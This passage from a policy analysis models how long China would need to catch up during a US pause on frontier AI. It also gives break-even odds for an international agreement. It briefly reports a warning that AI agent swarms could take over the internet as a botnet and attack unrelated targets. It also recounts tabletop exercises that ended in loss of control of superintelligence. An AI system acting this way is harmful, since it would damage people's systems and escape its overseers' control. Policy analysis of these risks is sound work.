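They divide the sources of Chinese capability into homegrown ones (domestic chips, talent and data) and American ones (such as smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as research assistants). The American sources would not all run out during a pause. Distillation stops helping once China has matched the best American model, but smuggled chips keep speeding up Chinese research.

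### Drawing level and crossing the threshold

Suppose the US stops permanently, China catches up in month 12, and the danger threshold is six months of progress at the US pace beyond where the US stopped. Without a pause, the US would cross the threshold in month 6. The dates below are this report's own illustration based on Gan's constant-speed formula, and they are not forecasts.

If the raw lead is six months, China needs 12 months to catch up. Under the formula, about 80 percent of its progress at the moment of the halt then comes from diffusion and 20 percent from its own research. China was keeping pace with the US before the halt, so its own research must be about 20 percent as fast as American progress. From month 12 it has nothing left to copy and advances only at the speed of its own research. It therefore needs about 30 months to make the progress the US would have made in six,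 and crosses the threshold around month 42.

Let u be the ratio of diffusion to China's own research at the halt. China then crosses in month 12 + 6(1 + u). The value of u is about 1.4 for a raw lead of eight months, 3.9 for six months and 15.8 for four months.

| Raw lead | Speed of China's own research, compared with American progress | Months from drawing level to the threshold | Month in which China crosses | Month in which China crosses if nobody pauses |
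|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 42% | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| 6 months | 20% | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| 4 months | 6% | 101 | 113 | 10 |

On the relative-lead view, these three cases end equally badly, because the US loses its lead in month 12 in all of them. On the absolute-capability view, they differ greatly, because the world goes without a dangerous system for about two years in one case and more than nine in another.

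For a given catch-up time, the shortest lead gives the longest delay. If China is only four months behind but would still need a year to catch up, it must be getting almost all its progress from the US. But a short lead isn't good news in itself, since China might instead be four months behind because it is good at research. If it copied nothing, it would catch up in month 4 and cross the threshold in month 10, as it would have without the halt. The halt would then delay the first dangerous system by four months, from month 6 to month 10. In this model, a permanent halt always delays the first crossing by at least the raw lead, and any copying adds to the delay.

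The 113-month figure is hard to believe because it requires Chinese researchers to work at 6 percent of American speed when they have nobody to follow. Parrack estimates that a leading American company does research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese rival. At that ratio, with a six-month lead and constant speeds, China would draw level after about eight months and cross the threshold in about month 20.

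All three dates in the table are also too late, because they assume constant speeds, which leave out growing compute and AI's help with research. With the same threshold, Gan's full model gives roughly month 28 instead of month 42.

The US could instead restart at full speed when China draws level. It would then cross the threshold in month 18, ahead of China. The pause would have delayed the first dangerous system by a year without changing who builds it. In the full model, the delay is only about nine months because the US restarts with more compute.

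Slowing down delays the crossing by less but keeps the US ahead throughout. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo suggested requiring AI companies to spend 80 percent of their compute on customers and 20 percent on research and training. He guessed that this would slow American progress by 25 or 50 percent. In the constant-speed model, the US would then cross the threshold in month 8 or month 12, still ahead of China.

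### When the threshold is close

The distinction between drawing level and crossing the threshold matters less the closer the threshold is to the frozen frontier. If the threshold is one month of American progress away and the raw lead is six months, China crosses it about five months after drawing level. If the threshold is just above the frontier, the two dates are practically the same, and "12 months" is a good estimate for both.

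If the threshold is at or below the frozen frontier, the US already has a dangerous system when it stops. A pause that leaves existing systems in use doesn't remove that danger, and it does little to keep China from building a dangerous system too. For example, if the threshold is two months of American progress below the frontier, China crosses it in about month 6 when the US halts and in month 4 when nobody does. The US would do more good by restricting or withdrawing its most capable systems and guarding their weights.

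In September 2026 Amodei gave a timeline for a threshold of this kind, warning that a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months. He described a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expected the possible damage to keep growing after that if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

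His dates run from March to September 2027. For a pause that began in early December 2026, the threshold would be about three to nine months of American progress away. With a six-month raw lead and a 12-month catch-up time, China would cross it between months 27 and 56 at constant speeds. At the research speeds Parrack estimates, it would do so between months 14 and 25. Even the shortest of these delays is longer than the American lead, so an early threshold date can be an argument for stopping now.

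The argument is much weaker for anyone who thinks the threshold has already been crossed, and the date is only one well-informed person's worry. The threshold is also fairly low. An internet-wide botnet would be a disaster, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear human extinction, which would presumably require a more capable system. A pause early enough to prevent the botnet would leave a larger margin before AI reaches that level.

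Amodei's warning depends on how badly the agents behave as well as how capable they are. If researchers learned to train agents that didn't attack unrelated targets, the same capability would be less dangerous, so safety research can raise the threshold. The threshold may also differ between countries. A Chinese company that had not learned the same lessons could reach its threshold at a level of capability that American companies handled safely.

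When the threshold is distant, the timing of the pause matters more. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On his view, a year without progress is worth more now than it was then, even though either would delay the threshold by about the same amount.

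### How likely an agreement has to be

Whether a delay is worth the lost lead depends on the dates, but also on how good or bad the possible futures are and how likely a pause is to become a general agreement that includes China. A simple break-even calculation, also an original illustration, shows how these judgments combine.

Give a catastrophe the value 0 and a future in which the US leads and AI goes well the value 1. Let R be the value of racing, F the value of a pause in which China refuses to join and reaches dangerous AI first, and A the value of a pause that becomes a general agreement. If the chance of an agreement is p, pausing is worth pA + (1 − p)F. It beats racing when

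p > (R − F)/(A − F).

The top of the fraction is what the US loses if the pause fails. The bottom is the difference between a pause that succeeds and one that fails.

A pessimist might expect a 90 percent chance of catastrophe if the US wins the AI race and 95 percent if China does, and think a future led by China would be worth half as much as one led by the US. Racing is then worth 0.10, and a failed pause is worth half of 0.05, or 0.025. If an agreement is worth 0.80, pausing is better than racing when the chance of getting an agreement is above 0.075/0.775, or about 10 percent.

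An optimist puts the risk at 10 percent for racing and 20 percent for a failed pause, and agrees that a future led by China is worth half as much. Racing is then worth 0.90 and a failed pause 0.40, which is half of 0.80. Even if an agreement is worth 0.95, pausing is better than racing only if the chance of an agreement is above 0.50/0.55, or about 91 percent.

The catch-up time isn't in the formula, so the pessimist and the optimist can agree on how long China needs to catch up and still disagree about the value of a pause. A longer catch-up time matters indirectly, because it gives diplomats more time and may raise the chance of an agreement. But no plausible amount of extra negotiating time is likely to raise that chance to the 91 percent the optimist needs.

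If it makes no difference who builds a dangerous system, R equals F and the bar is zero, so any chance of an agreement justifies a pause. This result holds only if the two futures are equally valuable as well as equally risky. Someone who puts both risks at 90 percent but thinks a future led by China is worth half as much needs about a 7 percent chance of an agreement to justify a pause.

80,000 Hours reports rough estimates from the AI Futures Project for two of the inputs. The project's researchers put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 percent even under such a plan. If that risk makes an agreement worth 0.85, the pessimist's bar for the chance of an agreement is 9 percent, which is within the project's range. At the same value, the optimist would prefer racing even to a guaranteed agreement,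 though a real optimist would presumably expect an agreement to be safer than Kokotajlo does.

The comparison is not exact, because 5 to 20 percent is the chance that such a deal happens at all, and the relevant figure is the chance of a deal after an American pause. Kokotajlo thinks China would take talks more seriously if the US had already accepted costly limits on its own industry, so that chance might be higher. But China might join an agreement even if the US kept racing until the deal was signed, and a pause deserves credit only for making an agreement more likely. If the chance of a deal without a pause is 5 percent, racing is worth more than the simple formula assumes, and the pessimist's bar rises from 10 to 14 percent.

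Amodei would probably object to treating the risks as fixed. In November he rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. That puts him much closer to the optimist, if companies make those choices. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His objection is a good one, and it also supports a pause, since careful work during the pause could change the odds of what follows.

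### What the option to resume changes

The break-even bar falls if the US can restart before China takes the lead, as in the plan Lifland favors. If s is the chance that the US restarts in time after talks fail, then the value of a failed pause in the same formula becomes sR + (1 − s)F instead of F.

| Chance that the US resumes in time | Chance of agreement the pessimist needs | Chance of agreement the optimist needs |
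|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 5% | 83% |
| 80% | 2% | 67% |
| 90% | 1% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The option to restart is very valuable to the pessimist, who needed only a modest chance of agreement even without it. It makes little difference to the optimist unless a restart is nearly certain. Even with a 90% chance that the US resumes in time, the optimist still needs a 50% chance of a deal to favor a pause.

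A government can't easily be that sure. If it plans for a 12-month catch-up time and the true figure is seven months, it may discover its mistake five months too late. Parrack's argument about compute therefore matters even to people who think the lead in models is important, because extra compute would help the US recover from a late restart.

The table assumes that the US resumes with the same risk it had before the pause. If safety research lowers that risk, pausing can be worthwhile even with no hope of an agreement. For example, if research cuts the pessimist's risk from 90 percent to 85, a resumed race is worth 0.15 instead of 0.10, and pausing beats racing if the US has more than a 60 percent chance of resuming in time. The same proportional cut lowers the optimist's risk only from 10 percent to about 9.4, so with no hope of an agreement, the optimist would pause only if the chance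 of resuming in time were about 99 percent or higher.

The 12-month American pause in Gan's main scenario needs no agreement. Anyone who accepted the scenario's optimistic assumptions would have no reason to wait for China to agree.

### A high risk doesn't make the lead irrelevant

Losing the lead is proportionally worse for the pessimist than for the optimist. The pessimist thinks racing is worth four times as much as a failed pause (0.10 against 0.025), while the optimist thinks it is worth a little over twice as much (0.90 against 0.40). The difference between the two bars, 10 and 91 percent, therefore doesn't mean that the lead stops mattering once the risk is high enough.

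The pessimist's bar is low because an agreement would be eight times as good as racing. Suppose instead that an agreement only delayed the race by a few months and cut the American risk from 90 to 85 percent, and that the US still got there first. The agreement would then be worth 0.15, and the pessimist would need a 60 percent chance of getting it. That bar is six times as high as before, even though the risks of racing and of a failed pause haven't changed. Someone who argues for a pause because the risk is high therefore also has to say what the pause would achieve.

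In Gan's model, the benefit of a pause can depend heavily on how companies use the time. If American companies stop for 12 months and move their research compute into safety, the risk falls from 80 percent to 29 percent. If they instead use all their compute to serve customers during those 12 months, the risk falls only to 71 percent, and over four fifths of the benefit is lost. When the slower country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes too, the difference is small, with a risk of 94 percent with the safety research and 96 percent without it.

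An agreement can also last for years and achieve very little. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, and about ten of them began with the US and China already wanting something like Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours about one where the players sharply restricted compute but didn't make research transparent. Few people could work with the AI systems, so alignment research made little progress. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, raced to superintelligence and lost control. He recalled this kind of failure happening about twice. A game is weak evidence about what governments would do, but a real pause could plausibly fail the same way.

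Experts disagree about how much even a well-used year would achieve. Kokotajlo thinks that solving alignment will probably take more than a year, and that a decade might not be enough if only humans did the research. Like Larsen and Dean, he values a 12-month catch-up time mainly because diplomats can use it.

Amodei is more hopeful than Kokotajlo about what researchers could do with a year or two, which gives him a stronger reason to pause. If a single year can greatly reduce the risk, a pause may be worthwhile even if China never joins. Amodei still opposes such a pause, presumably because he thinks careful companies can get much of the same benefit by slowing down, without letting an authoritarian state develop powerful AI first. His position is consistent, but it depends on companies being careful and slowing down for long enough.

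An agreement might also make the lead less important. Kokotajlo argues that a six-month gap doesn't matter much if both countries have agreed not to have an intelligence explosion. A supporter of the relative-lead view who finds this convincing should value an agreement more, even if it lets China catch up. The lead would still be worth keeping in case the agreement collapsed.

### Short, medium and long catch-up times

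A longer catch-up time makes a pause more attractive on all three positions. On the absolute-capability view, it means more time without a stronger system anywhere. On the relative-lead view, it means each month of pausing uses up less of the lead. For those who want to use the lead for a pause and then resume development, it leaves more time for talks. Supporters of the three positions disagree about how long is long enough because they compare the catch-up time with different things.

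People who hold the absolute-capability view compare the catch-up estimate with the distance to the danger threshold and the time researchers need. Supporters of the relative-lead view compare it with the length of the pause, and want the US to be clearly ahead when the pause ends. A government that plans to resume development has to compare it with the time it takes to negotiate and set up inspections, plus a margin in case the estimate is wrong.

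| Catch-up time | Absolute-capability view | Relative-lead view | Spend the lead, then resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months or less, for instance because China has stolen the best American model | The pause may buy little if the threshold is close. It could still buy a year or more if China's own research is slow. | Oppose a pause, because China draws level almost at once and may pull ahead. | Don't stop yet. Improve security and start talks while development continues at a slower pace. |
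| Seven to 12 months, the likely range for a six-month raw lead | Support a pause, mainly as a step toward an agreement. Nobody passes the frozen frontier for most of a year. | Oppose a full pause, which would use up the whole lead. A delay of a month or two may be acceptable. | Stop for part of the time and keep several months in reserve. There is time to test whether China wants a deal, but probably not to set up full verification. |
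| Two years or more | Strongly support a pause. Researchers gain a useful amount of time even if China never joins. | A pause of several months is affordable, but an open-ended one still ends with China ahead. | Pause and negotiate. Diplomats may have time to reach a deal and prepare inspections before the US has to restart. |
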